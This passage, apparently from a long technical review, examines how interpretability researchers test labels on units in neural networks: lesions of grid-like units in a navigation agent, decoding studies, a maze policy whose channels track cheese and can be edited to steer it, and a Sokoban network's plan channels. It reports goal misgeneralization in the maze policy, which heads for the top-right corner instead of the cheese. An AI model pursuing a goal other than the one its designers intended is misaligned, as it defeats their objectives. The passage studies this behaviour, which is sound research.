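With the grid-like units silenced, the agent therefore reached the goal two to three fewer times per episode than with either control lesion. The difference is 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, an episode with the random lesion would score higher than one with the grid lesion about 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that the effect was mild because they had trained this agent with random parts of its goal code missing, so that a lesion would not make it fail completely.

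The control lesions did not quite match the grid lesion, however. Banino and colleagues excluded strongly directional units from both control lesions, and in the random lesion they did so explicitly to preserve the agent's sense of direction. They report no such exclusion for the grid lesion. In the original path-integration network, 14 of the 129 grid-like units were also directional, so some of the extra damage may come from losing direction signals. The grid lesion also left the agent's code for its current position intact, so the experiment tested whether grid-like units matter for remembering and reaching a goal, but not for path integration.

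### The same labels in networks that do not navigate

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial cell types in networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, each with random weights and after training on photographs. A simulated agent moved at random over a square patch of floor in a virtual laboratory, and the networks processed images of what it saw but had no influence on where it went.

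The patch had 289 positions, with 24 views from each. Luo, Mok and Love applied the border and direction scores described above, and counted a unit as place-like if its map had a region of activity within a certain range of sizes. Many units in both early and late layers passed. Most responded to a mixture of variables, often place and direction together. Networks with random weights also contained units that passed.

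A unit with random weights may have an activity map that looks like a place cell's, because the view changes gradually as the agent moves. If the unit responds to the edge of a cupboard, for example, it will be more active in the parts of the room where that edge is prominent.

Luo, Mok and Love also trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall from the activity of a whole layer. Trained on 30% of the positions, the decoders predicted all three at new positions much better than guesses that ignored the image, even for the untrained networks. The researchers then excluded the units with the highest place, direction or border scores and trained new decoders on the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they excluded a large share of the units, and excluding the same number at random had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest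 weights in the original decoder reduced accuracy more, although the remaining units still carried some spatial information.

This test differs from a lesion because it involves training a new decoder. If unit A failed in the first section's sum circuit, a newly trained readout could steer perfectly from the unused unit B, but the network itself would drive straight on. The exclusions show that spatial information is spread over many units, but they would give the same result even if the network's later layers relied entirely on the excluded units.

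### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published three reviews alongside the first version of the paper. One reviewer argued that the labelled units only loosely resembled the brain's cells. The activity of head-direction cells in animals hardly varies with position, but that of the network's direction units did. Its border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, and place units whose activity did not vary with direction were a small minority. Another reviewer pointed out that many of the brain's spatial cells keep working in the dark, where units driven by images would have no input.

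The analysis also left out grid cells, as the remaining reviewer noted. This limits what the study implies for DeepMind's agent. The study shows how easily place, direction and border labels arise from visual input, but the regular triangular pattern of a grid cell's activity across the floor is harder to explain from visual input.

The reviewers also disputed the word "superfluous". One wrote that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. To support the claim, the reviewer argued, the researchers would need to lesion the tuned units in a network that performs navigation tasks. The reviewer also wrote that a control has to be compared with the brain quantitatively, and that the case for spatial cells in animals also rests on experiments that manipulate them.

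In a provisional response, Luo, Mok and Love said their networks were null models, meant to show what the usual criteria detect in a system with no spatial purpose, and not a proposed model of the brain. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision and to vary the room. The reply is convincing about the labels, because if random networks can pass a criterion, passing it is weak evidence of a spatial function. It does not answer the objection about navigation, because nothing in these networks depends on knowing where the agent is.

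### Two controls for a labelled unit

The dispute suggests that anyone who labels a unit in a controller should first check that the label is rarer in an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs. DeepMind's grid-like units pass this test. Banino and colleagues measured the units of 500 untrained networks and found that 95% of them scored below a value that was lower than the threshold they used. Fewer than 5% of untrained units could therefore count as grid-like, compared with 25.2% after training. The contrast is weaker for border units, at fewer than 5% before training and 8.7% after.

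Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, compared the grid scores of many path-integrating networks with those of 620 neurons recorded in mice. In most architectures, though not the one that matched best overall, the scores matched the mouse data better before training than after. A network can therefore resemble the brain's mixture of cells before it has learned anything.

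Passing this control shows that training favours the pattern, perhaps only as a by-product. A unit that fails may still be useful, because later layers may learn to use a unit that happened to track position from the start.

The second control is to remove equally active units without a label, which should do less damage than removing labelled units. The units must be equally active because silencing one that is active all over the arena disturbs the network more than silencing one that is active only in a corner, whatever the two represent. DeepMind's third lesion comes close to this control. The researchers chose non-grid units with a similar number of active patches, but did not report matching the overall level of activity.

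Nayebi and colleagues applied a version of this control to path integration. Most neurons in the entorhinal cortex don't fit a named type. To test whether such "heterogeneous" units matter, the researchers took their two best networks and removed either all the units with grid scores above 0.3 (21–24% of a layer) or all those with border scores above 0.5 (16–20%). They compared the results with those from removing the same number of heterogeneous units, chosen at random 100 times.

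No removal reduced performance by more than 1–4%. With stricter thresholds, which counted only the clearest grid and border units, removing those units did about as much damage as removing heterogeneous ones. With the loosest thresholds, grid units mattered slightly more in one network and slightly less in the other. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that units with clear labels, such as grid or border, may be no more important than the rest. The data fit that conclusion, but performance hardly drops when a quarter of a layer is removed, so any difference between groups would be hard to detect. The remaining units may have compensated for whichever group was removed.

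In a later experiment, described in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 4,096 recurrent units to path integrate in three environments. Removing the units with the highest grid scores did about as much harm as removing random ones. The researchers then looked for groups of units whose joint activity had a simple structure, and found 604 whose combined states formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in all three environments. Removing 200 of these units broke up the torus and almost completely destroyed path integration.

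Most of the 604 units had maps with stripes instead of grids. Only 56 of these important units were also among the 604 with the highest grid scores, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance. A search based on grid scores would have missed most of the important units.

Neither study contradicts DeepMind's lesion result. Both removed units from a network that estimates position along a given path, while DeepMind's researchers removed them from an agent's memory of its goal. Grid-like units could help an agent compare two places even if other units track its position. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a model that path integrates without any grid cells, but cautions that this does not rule out grid cells as a basis for path integration in the brain.

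### Easily read neurons in image classifiers

Researchers had already compared labels with importance in image classifiers, which do not control anything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score with the same form as the border score. Here m is the unit's average activity for its preferred class of image, and n is its average for all the other classes:

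selectivity = (m − n) / (m + n)

A unit that is active only for cats scores 1 for selectivity. The researchers silenced units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images increased. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. Selective units were no more important in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

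Overall accuracy understates the importance of selective units, though. If only one of the 1,000 classes depends on a unit, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network can no longer recognise that class. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes other experiments in which removing class-specific neurons had a smaller but still noticeable effect on overall performance. Removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, which suggests redundancy.

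Later work partly confirmed the finding. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study that got the same result for single units but found signs of a benefit from selectivity when it removed many units together. The paper also cites an experiment in which units selective for edge orientation were more important than less selective ones. The 2018 result therefore applies to selectivity for whole classes, and Morcos and colleagues had warned that it might not extend to simpler features.

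Removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing class-selective neurons does more damage in the first epochs of training than later on. A unit that is easy to interpret may therefore be left over from early training, when the network relied more on such units.

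### From decoding to use

Whether decoding accuracy shows that a network uses particular units depends largely on whether the decoder is part of the network. Luo, Mok and Love used probes that they trained after the fact. Nayebi and colleagues instead read position from the network's own output units, which they did not retrain after removing units. A loss of accuracy in their test shows that the network's readout depended on the removed units. It still doesn't show how an agent would behave, because a controller may work with a poor position estimate in an open arena but fail with the same estimate at a narrow doorway.

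Banino and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the distance between DeepMind's agent and its goal, using activity in the network that chooses the agent's actions. The correlation between predicted and actual distance was 0.45 after the random lesion and 0.38 after the grid lesion, so decoding accuracy and score were both lower after the grid lesion. In the intact agent, larger decoding errors tended to be followed shortly by less accurate homing, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of this correlation may have a common cause. For example, if the agent has lost track of its position, both the decoded distance and the route will be wrong.

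The same gap exists in animals. The mouse study *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* found that researchers could decode the animal's accumulated movements from its grid cells, and that drift in the grid's orientation correlated with the direction the mouse took home. The study did not establish whether the grid cells carry out the path integration or receive the result from elsewhere.

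Researchers could narrow the question in an artificial agent by combining DeepMind's two interventions. They could replace the activity of the 64 most grid-like units in the goal code with those units' activity at another location, and leave the other 192 units unchanged. If the agent then headed for the new location, but did not when researchers instead swapped the activity of 64 equally active non-grid units, the grid-like units would be determining where it goes.

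## A maze-solving network whose channels track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) carried out a swap of this kind in a network that moves a mouse through mazes. They picked out a group of channels that seemed to hold the location of a piece of cheese, replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes, and checked whether the mouse changed course. They could judge their edits against the effect of moving the real cheese.

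### Cheese or corner

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a series of networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a square in the top-right corner, and the size of that square differed for each network. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a five-by-five square. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put.

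During training, heading for the cheese was nearly the same as heading for the top-right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the two goals can require different paths. The network then sometimes shows goal misgeneralization, meaning that it still moves competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Mini and colleagues ran it in about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

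A statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was the most informative. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two (the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese) lowered it by less than a percentage point. The mouse often ignores cheese that is far from the corner, so even an edit that imitated such cheese perfectly would often have no effect.

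### Eleven channels out of 128

The network has a layer of 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and watched the grids. In channel 55, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. They looked through all 128 channels and found ten more that behaved this way.

Only the cheese moved, so the channels respond to the cheese and not just to something correlated with it. It is less clear whether training produced this response. In a convolutional layer, any channel that responds to yellow pixels will have a patch of activity that follows the cheese. The patch also has to stay near the cheese, because at this depth a pixel in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations. Some channels in an untrained network might therefore appear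 to track the cheese too.

How the activations were displayed also mattered. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same layer by grouping maze positions according to their activations across all the channels. The groups were hard to interpret, even though the channels included channel 55. In an earlier layer, Trim and Grayston found channels that were active near the mouse but none that was active only at the cheese.

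### Swapping in activations from another maze

To test their interpretation, Mini and colleagues used a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A hypothesis about part of a network implies that some differences between inputs should not matter to that part. The researcher replaces that part's activations with those from an input that differs only in these respects, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

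The hypothesis here was that the eleven channels depend only on the location of the cheese. For a given maze, A, the test works as follows:

1. Generate a second maze, B, with a different layout but with the cheese at the same coordinates.
2. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on A as far as this layer, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values, and leave the other 117 alone.
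4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the action probabilities with those of the intact network on A.
5. Repeat the procedure with a third maze, C, in which the cheese is somewhere else.

If the hypothesis is right, the activations from B should change nothing, while those from C should make the mouse act as if the cheese were where it is in C. Across 200 mazes, the activations from B changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, and those from C changed it in 40%.

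The most likely action changed in 40% of mazes, which shows that later layers use these channels, and the gap between the two figures shows that the location of the cheese accounts for much of their influence. In the other 60%, the action stayed the same. Some of those cases are compatible with the hypothesis, because the new location may lie along the same branch or in a region where the mouse would ignore real cheese. In others, the 117 untouched channels may still have carried the old location. Moving the real cheese to the same new places would help separate these explanations. The eleven channels would account for nearly the whole effect if that changed the action in 45% of mazes, but less than half of it if the action changed in 90%.

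The 40% also includes changes of action that didn't take the mouse towards the new location. Mini and colleagues show examples in which the mouse did go there, mostly when the location was near the top-right corner. When they took the activations from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

The 11% is evidence that the channels carry more than the cheese's location. They may also carry information about the walls or the mouse's position, enough to change some decisions.

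A second measurement included a control group of eleven other channels, chosen at random. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the channels chosen by eye, which is good evidence that the choice was sound. However, even with the cheese in the same place, replacing them had 70% of the effect of replacing them at random, which looks much worse for the hypothesis than 11% against 40%.

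Part of the reason may be that averaging over all squares gives little weight to the few where the mouse has a real choice. A reader commenting on the team's original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it. The control channels may also have been less influential to begin with. Replacing channel 52, which the team picked at random to compare with channel 55, changed the probabilities by only 0.06% wherever the cheese was. Replacing channel 55 changed them by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere. A fairer control would use channels that affect the actions as strongly as channel 55 but don't follow the cheese.

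### Moving the mouse by changing one number

If later layers read the location of the cheese from channel 55, writing a false location into it should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze and set the channel's activation at the corresponding point to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese, although it was hard to steer to some areas this way.

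To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of a maze in turn. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path to the target:

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i. Taking the root keeps long paths from scoring low merely because they are long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695.

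These scores are not success rates, and a small gap between them can make a large difference over a whole path. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a 20-step path without a mistake about once in 6,000 attempts. With probability 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,400. Real paths mix easy and hard steps, and a mouse that pauses or turns back may still arrive, so the actual rates will differ.

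Success also depended strongly on the target's location, which the averages don't show. Editing the seven channels that steered best gave a score of about 0.9 for targets on the path to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from that path. The mouse tends to follow that path even without the edit, so the edit accounts for only part of the 0.9, but it raised the average score at every distance. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, estimated informally that edits to about eleven activations would succeed 50% of the time for targets in the top left of a large maze and 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right.

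### What moving the real cheese revealed

Mini and colleagues then left the network unedited and put real cheese on each target square. This attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did. They reasoned that if the eleven channels were the network's only source of information about the cheese, editing them should have worked about as well. They concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

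The conclusion is probably right, but some of the shortfall could come from a poor imitation of the cheese in the right channels. Real cheese produces a patch of moderate values in each channel, with a shape that may differ between channels, while the edit produces a single spike. To avoid this problem, researchers could run the network on the same maze with the cheese moved, copy only the eleven channels from that run into the original run, and compare the result with actually moving the cheese. The later layers receive only the 128 channels, so copying all of them would reproduce the effect of moving the cheese exactly, and any remaining gap would have to come from the other 117.

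In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded all 32,768 of the layer's activations at the mouse's starting square, with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". They subtracted this vector at every later step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, whereas zeroing channel 55 alone had only weakened the attraction. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the vector's effect was not just general damage. Subtracting the eleven channels' part of the vector and the rest separately would show how the effect divides between them.

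The eleven channels track the cheese, and the network uses them to choose its actions, but they are not enough to explain how it finds the cheese. Without the comparison with real cheese, the striking effect of editing one activation could easily have made the channels seem like a complete explanation.

There is also some doubt about whether the channels encode a motivation or a belief. Mini and colleagues describe them as part of the circuits for the goal of reaching the cheese. A commenter on the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. Redirecting the mouse cannot distinguish the two, since a false belief and a redirected motivation would both send it to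 the new place. Experiments with the cheese vector give some support to the belief reading. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, though a stronger motivation should have, and subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Also, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.

### Edit strengths and selection by eye

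Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese, so an activation of 5.5 is roughly nine times as large. Mini and colleagues chose this strength by trying a range of values on one maze. They also tuned the eleven-channel edit, settling on a strength of 1.0 per channel. Tuning is a reasonable way to find out how far the mouse can be steered, but it is a problem for explaining the network's normal behaviour, because an unusually large activation may affect later layers in ways that ordinary values do not.

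Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which an intervention produced the expected behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens. The resampling test is less prone to the problem because it gives each channel values that the channel really produces, though their combination with the other 117 channels may still be unusual. It is therefore better evidence that the network normally uses the channels than the more dramatic single edit is.

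Choosing channels by eye could have missed some that don't show a bright patch following the cheese. A channel could encode the cheese's location in a scattered pattern, or only in combination with other channels. Some channels that look right also don't steer the mouse well. Four of the eleven were left out of the seven "effective" channels, including channel 42, which influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. A numerical criterion fixed in advance, such as how closely a channel's highest activation follows the cheese over several hundred mazes, would make the selection repeatable and allow a comparison with an untrained network.

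### From the cheese to the next move

Mini and colleagues did not work out how the later layers turn the eleven channels into a move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains the corresponding step in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project from July 2023, studied the same maze network but started near its output. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was much more active when the path led up.

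In mazes like those used in training, a total activation above 30 in this channel meant the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was outside its training area, it usually lay in another direction, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time at decision squares with activation this high. Anyone who tested only training mazes would therefore have thought "the path to the cheese leads up" was a correct label, but "go up" describes the channel better in both settings.

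The project tested the "go up" label for channel 121 by zeroing the channel in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. It newly found the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes and no longer found it in 3.5%. This supports the label and traces part of the mouse's pull towards the top-right corner to channel 121. But when the project zeroed 16 apparently important channels together in one maze, the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so it did not need those readable channels to find the cheese there.

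### An agent with several goals

Channels may track a single object only because the game has a single object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied a smaller network that plays Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key to open locks on the way to a gem. The thesis placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and replayed the same movements. It found that the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels.

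In a maze without locks, the unedited agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key in 94% of trials. This edit contained no information about where the green key was, so its success can't show that any particular activation stores that location. The thesis suggests that the added amount imitates a later stage of the game. Activations for regions the agent still has to visit are strongly negative, and they move close to zero as it collects the objects there.

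The thesis also reports edits like the one in channel 55, which set one location in one channel to a chosen value. Most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. A different edit set the activations in chosen regions to zero, a value they often take during play. The agent then avoided those regions and went to the remaining one in every trial, even when the objects had changed places. This is stronger evidence about how the network normally works, because the edit recreates the state of a region the agent has already cleared.

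## A Sokoban network that stores its plan in readable channels

Researchers have explained more of the Sokoban network than of the maze network. They found channels that encode where each box will go, then used the weights to work out how the network computes those channels' values.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. According to *SokoBench* (2026), which tests language models on the game, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in this class.

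Each level in these studies has four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 board with walls around the edge. The agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 points for every step.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) introduced the type of network used here to play Sokoban. "Model-free" means that the designers gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure. It has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each (96 in total). Before every move it runs through all three layers three times, and the last layer feeds back into the first. Each channel is a grid the size of the board, and its activations carry over from one move to the next. Each layer uses 3 by 3 sets of weights, called kernels, so a square's new activation depends mainly on the old activations of that square and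 its eight neighbours.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters for two billion steps. It solved 99.3% of new levels like those used in training, 76.6% of medium levels and 42.8% of hard ones. Making it process the opening position six extra times before moving raised its score on medium levels to 81.3%. The network sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, although it lost 0.1 points with each step. It seems to have learned to do this to gain computing time, because the extra processing removed about 75% of these early circles.

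### Probes that found a plan

A network can benefit from extra time without having a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for a plan by training probes on a separate network of the same type. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations at that square. The probes did much better than similar ones trained on the picture of the board, so the network had probably computed this information itself.

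Bush and colleagues found that the predictions, when drawn on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time. They also seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, as in a standard method called bidirectional search.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They added the probes' weight vectors to the activations to make the long route look like the plan. When they edited the final layer, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of trials and pushed the box along the longer route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

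Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes in 2024 and tested them on hard levels instead of handmade ones. When they edited activations to change the predicted direction of a box, the agent's move changed to match in 49.3% of cases. Editing the predicted direction of the agent worked in only 7.1%. The success rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent when they counted every case in which they could produce at least one of the alternative directions without getting the box stuck.

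### Labelling all 96 channels

The team then returned to the same network and looked at the channels directly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, an early version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected every channel while the network played and sorted the channels into groups:

| Group | What the activations mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
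| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The next move, across the whole grid | 4 |
| Entities | Targets and, in some channels, boxes or the agent | 8 |
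| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. To read a route from them, one starts at a box, finds the direction whose channel is active there, moves one square that way and repeats.

The raw pictures are messier than this suggests, because some channels mark a future move with a negative activation and many show the board shifted by a square or two. To correct for the shifts, the researchers tried each possible shift and kept the one that gave the best predictions of the channel's activations from the current board and the moves that followed. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the activations. The correlation was only 0.21 when the predictions used the current board alone, so these channels do more than copy the board. The unlabelled channels had a correlation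 of 0.40, not far below the 0.48 of the combined-path channels, so there is no sharp boundary between labelled and unlabelled channels.

Several channels represent the same direction partly because the network may need to store more than one plan for a square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps 10 to 50. If the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it, a short-term channel holds the push right and a long-term channel holds the push down. Until the first push happens, the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel. The inhibition then ends, and the later plan moves into the short-term "down" channel.

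### Wiping and overwriting the channels

If the path channels store the plan, the network should play badly when they lose their memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of a group of channels at each step with those the network produces when given the previous position and no memory of earlier ones. As in the resampling tests on the maze network, the replacements are activations the network can produce.

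On medium levels, wiping the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the memory the network uses to solve levels, although the other channels hold some too.

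Wiping a channel can't show whether its label is right, because wiping one labelled "up" would do the same damage if it encoded "down". To test the labels, the researchers overwrote activations to indicate a different move and checked whether the agent made it. They did this at 10,000 points during play. As with the probes' more generous score, they counted a success if they could make the agent take at least one of the alternative moves.

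| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the agent probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-movement channels scored low because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The test included moves with and without pushes, so the edited channels may have had no influence in many cases. Bush and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their edits to the agent's route nearly always worked in levels where the agent first had to walk some distance to the boxes. Scoring walking and pushing moves separately would test this explanation directly.

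The success rates should also be compared with chance. If an edit only made the network choose among the four moves at random, each attempt would succeed a quarter of the time, and at least one of three attempts would succeed in 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of cases. The scores for box movement and next actions are well above 58%, but the 53.2% for agent movement is below it, so it is weak evidence for those labels. Overwriting the same number of channels with deliberately wrong labels would show how much of each score comes from general disruption.

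The advantage of channels over probes is clearer for the agent than for boxes. The two box scores are only 3.8 percentage points apart, and each has a margin of error of more than two points. The probe's score also comes from hard levels, while the 2025 study mostly used medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that a probe gives weight to both the path channels and channels that merely correlate with the plan, so an edit based on the probe changes both.

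The probes weren't much better than single channels at prediction either. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, to compare ways of detecting that the agent was about to move left. A single channel scored 85.1, a probe trained on all the channels scored 85.0, and a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder scored 76.2.

### Reading the rules from the weights

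The labels describe what the channels hold but not how the plan gets there, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined the kernels that connect the channels. If a kernel from the "box right" channel to itself has one large weight, on the left-hand neighbour, every square receives the activation of the square to its left at each update, and a plan to push right spreads to the right. This fits the label, because a box pushed right arrives on the next square and can continue from there. A large weight on the right-hand neighbour would instead extend the route backwards, which is useful when the plan is built from a target.

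The weights between two channels can also confirm both channels' labels. In one layer, the kernel from a "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel shifts the pattern up by one square. This fits both labels, because an agent that pushes a box down must stand on the square above it. Unlike a recording, this evidence doesn't depend on which positions the agent visited. But a channel's incoming weights show only how the network computes it, and an unused copy, like unit B in the first section's sum circuit, could have the same incoming weights. To show that later stages use the channel, researchers need its outgoing weights and the overwriting tests.

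The resulting account of how the network makes and carries out a plan has six parts:

1. Kernels that process the picture start short pieces of route at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these pieces in a straight line, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels add turns.
3. A route stops growing when it receives signals that it has reached a target or an obstacle.
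4. Walls produce negative activations. The extension kernels carry these back along the route and prune it.
5. Where a box could go in several directions, the short-term channels for those directions inhibit one another until the strongest remains.
6. Other kernels copy the box's route into the agent-movement channels, which also find a way for the agent to reach the box. The next-action channels then pick out the immediate move.

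### One path on a small board

The table shows how these rules apply to a board with a single box. The arrows mark the route the network should end up with, and the outer edge of the board is a wall.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | |
| 2 | agent | box → | → | ↓ |
| 3 | | | wall | ↓ |
| 4 | | | wall | target |

At the start, the "right" and "down" channels for box movement both become active at B2, where the box is. The box can reach the target only from above, because C4 is a wall, so "down" also becomes active at D3.

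Suppose for simplicity that routes grow by one square per update. In the first update, "right" spreads from B2 to C2, and "down" spreads from B2 to B3. The route from the target grows backwards, so "down" spreads from D3 to D2. A push to the right from C2 would take the box to D2, where "down" is now active. The two pieces therefore join into a complete route: right, right, down, down.

Meanwhile, the other route continues down from B3 to B4, where it meets the outer wall. "Down" becomes negative at B4, and over the next two updates the negative activation spreads back through B3 to the box's square, B2, and weakens "down" there.

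Suppose "right" now has an activation of 0.8 at B2 and "down" has 0.6, and that each loses half of the other's value at every update. After one update they are at 0.5 and 0.2, and after two they are at 0.4 and −0.05. A modest lead has become a clear choice. (These numbers are invented, but the trained kernels have the same effect.)

The agent is to the left of the box, so it can push right twice. It then walks up and right to D1, above the box, and pushes down twice. These six steps would earn 10.4 points: 10 for the level and 1 for the box, minus 0.6 for the steps. After each move, signals from the new picture erase the part of the plan that the agent has carried out.

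In the real network, each layer can extend the plan by one square, so routes grow faster. On a 20-by-20 board, routes grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### Predictions from the proposed rules

Taufeeque and colleagues based several experiments on their reading of the weights. The first used a level with two equally good routes for a box. In the intact network, one route soon suppressed the other. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as expected if the network uses those kernels to choose between routes.

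Another experiment tested pruning on a board where a route growing backwards from the target runs into a wall. Normally, negative activation spreads back from the wall and the network finds another route. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to connect it through the wall.

The researchers repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activation. Making the negative activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that short-term channels also use negative activations to choose between directions and to avoid getting boxes stuck. This is plausible, but pruning then explains only about half of the short-term cases they tested.

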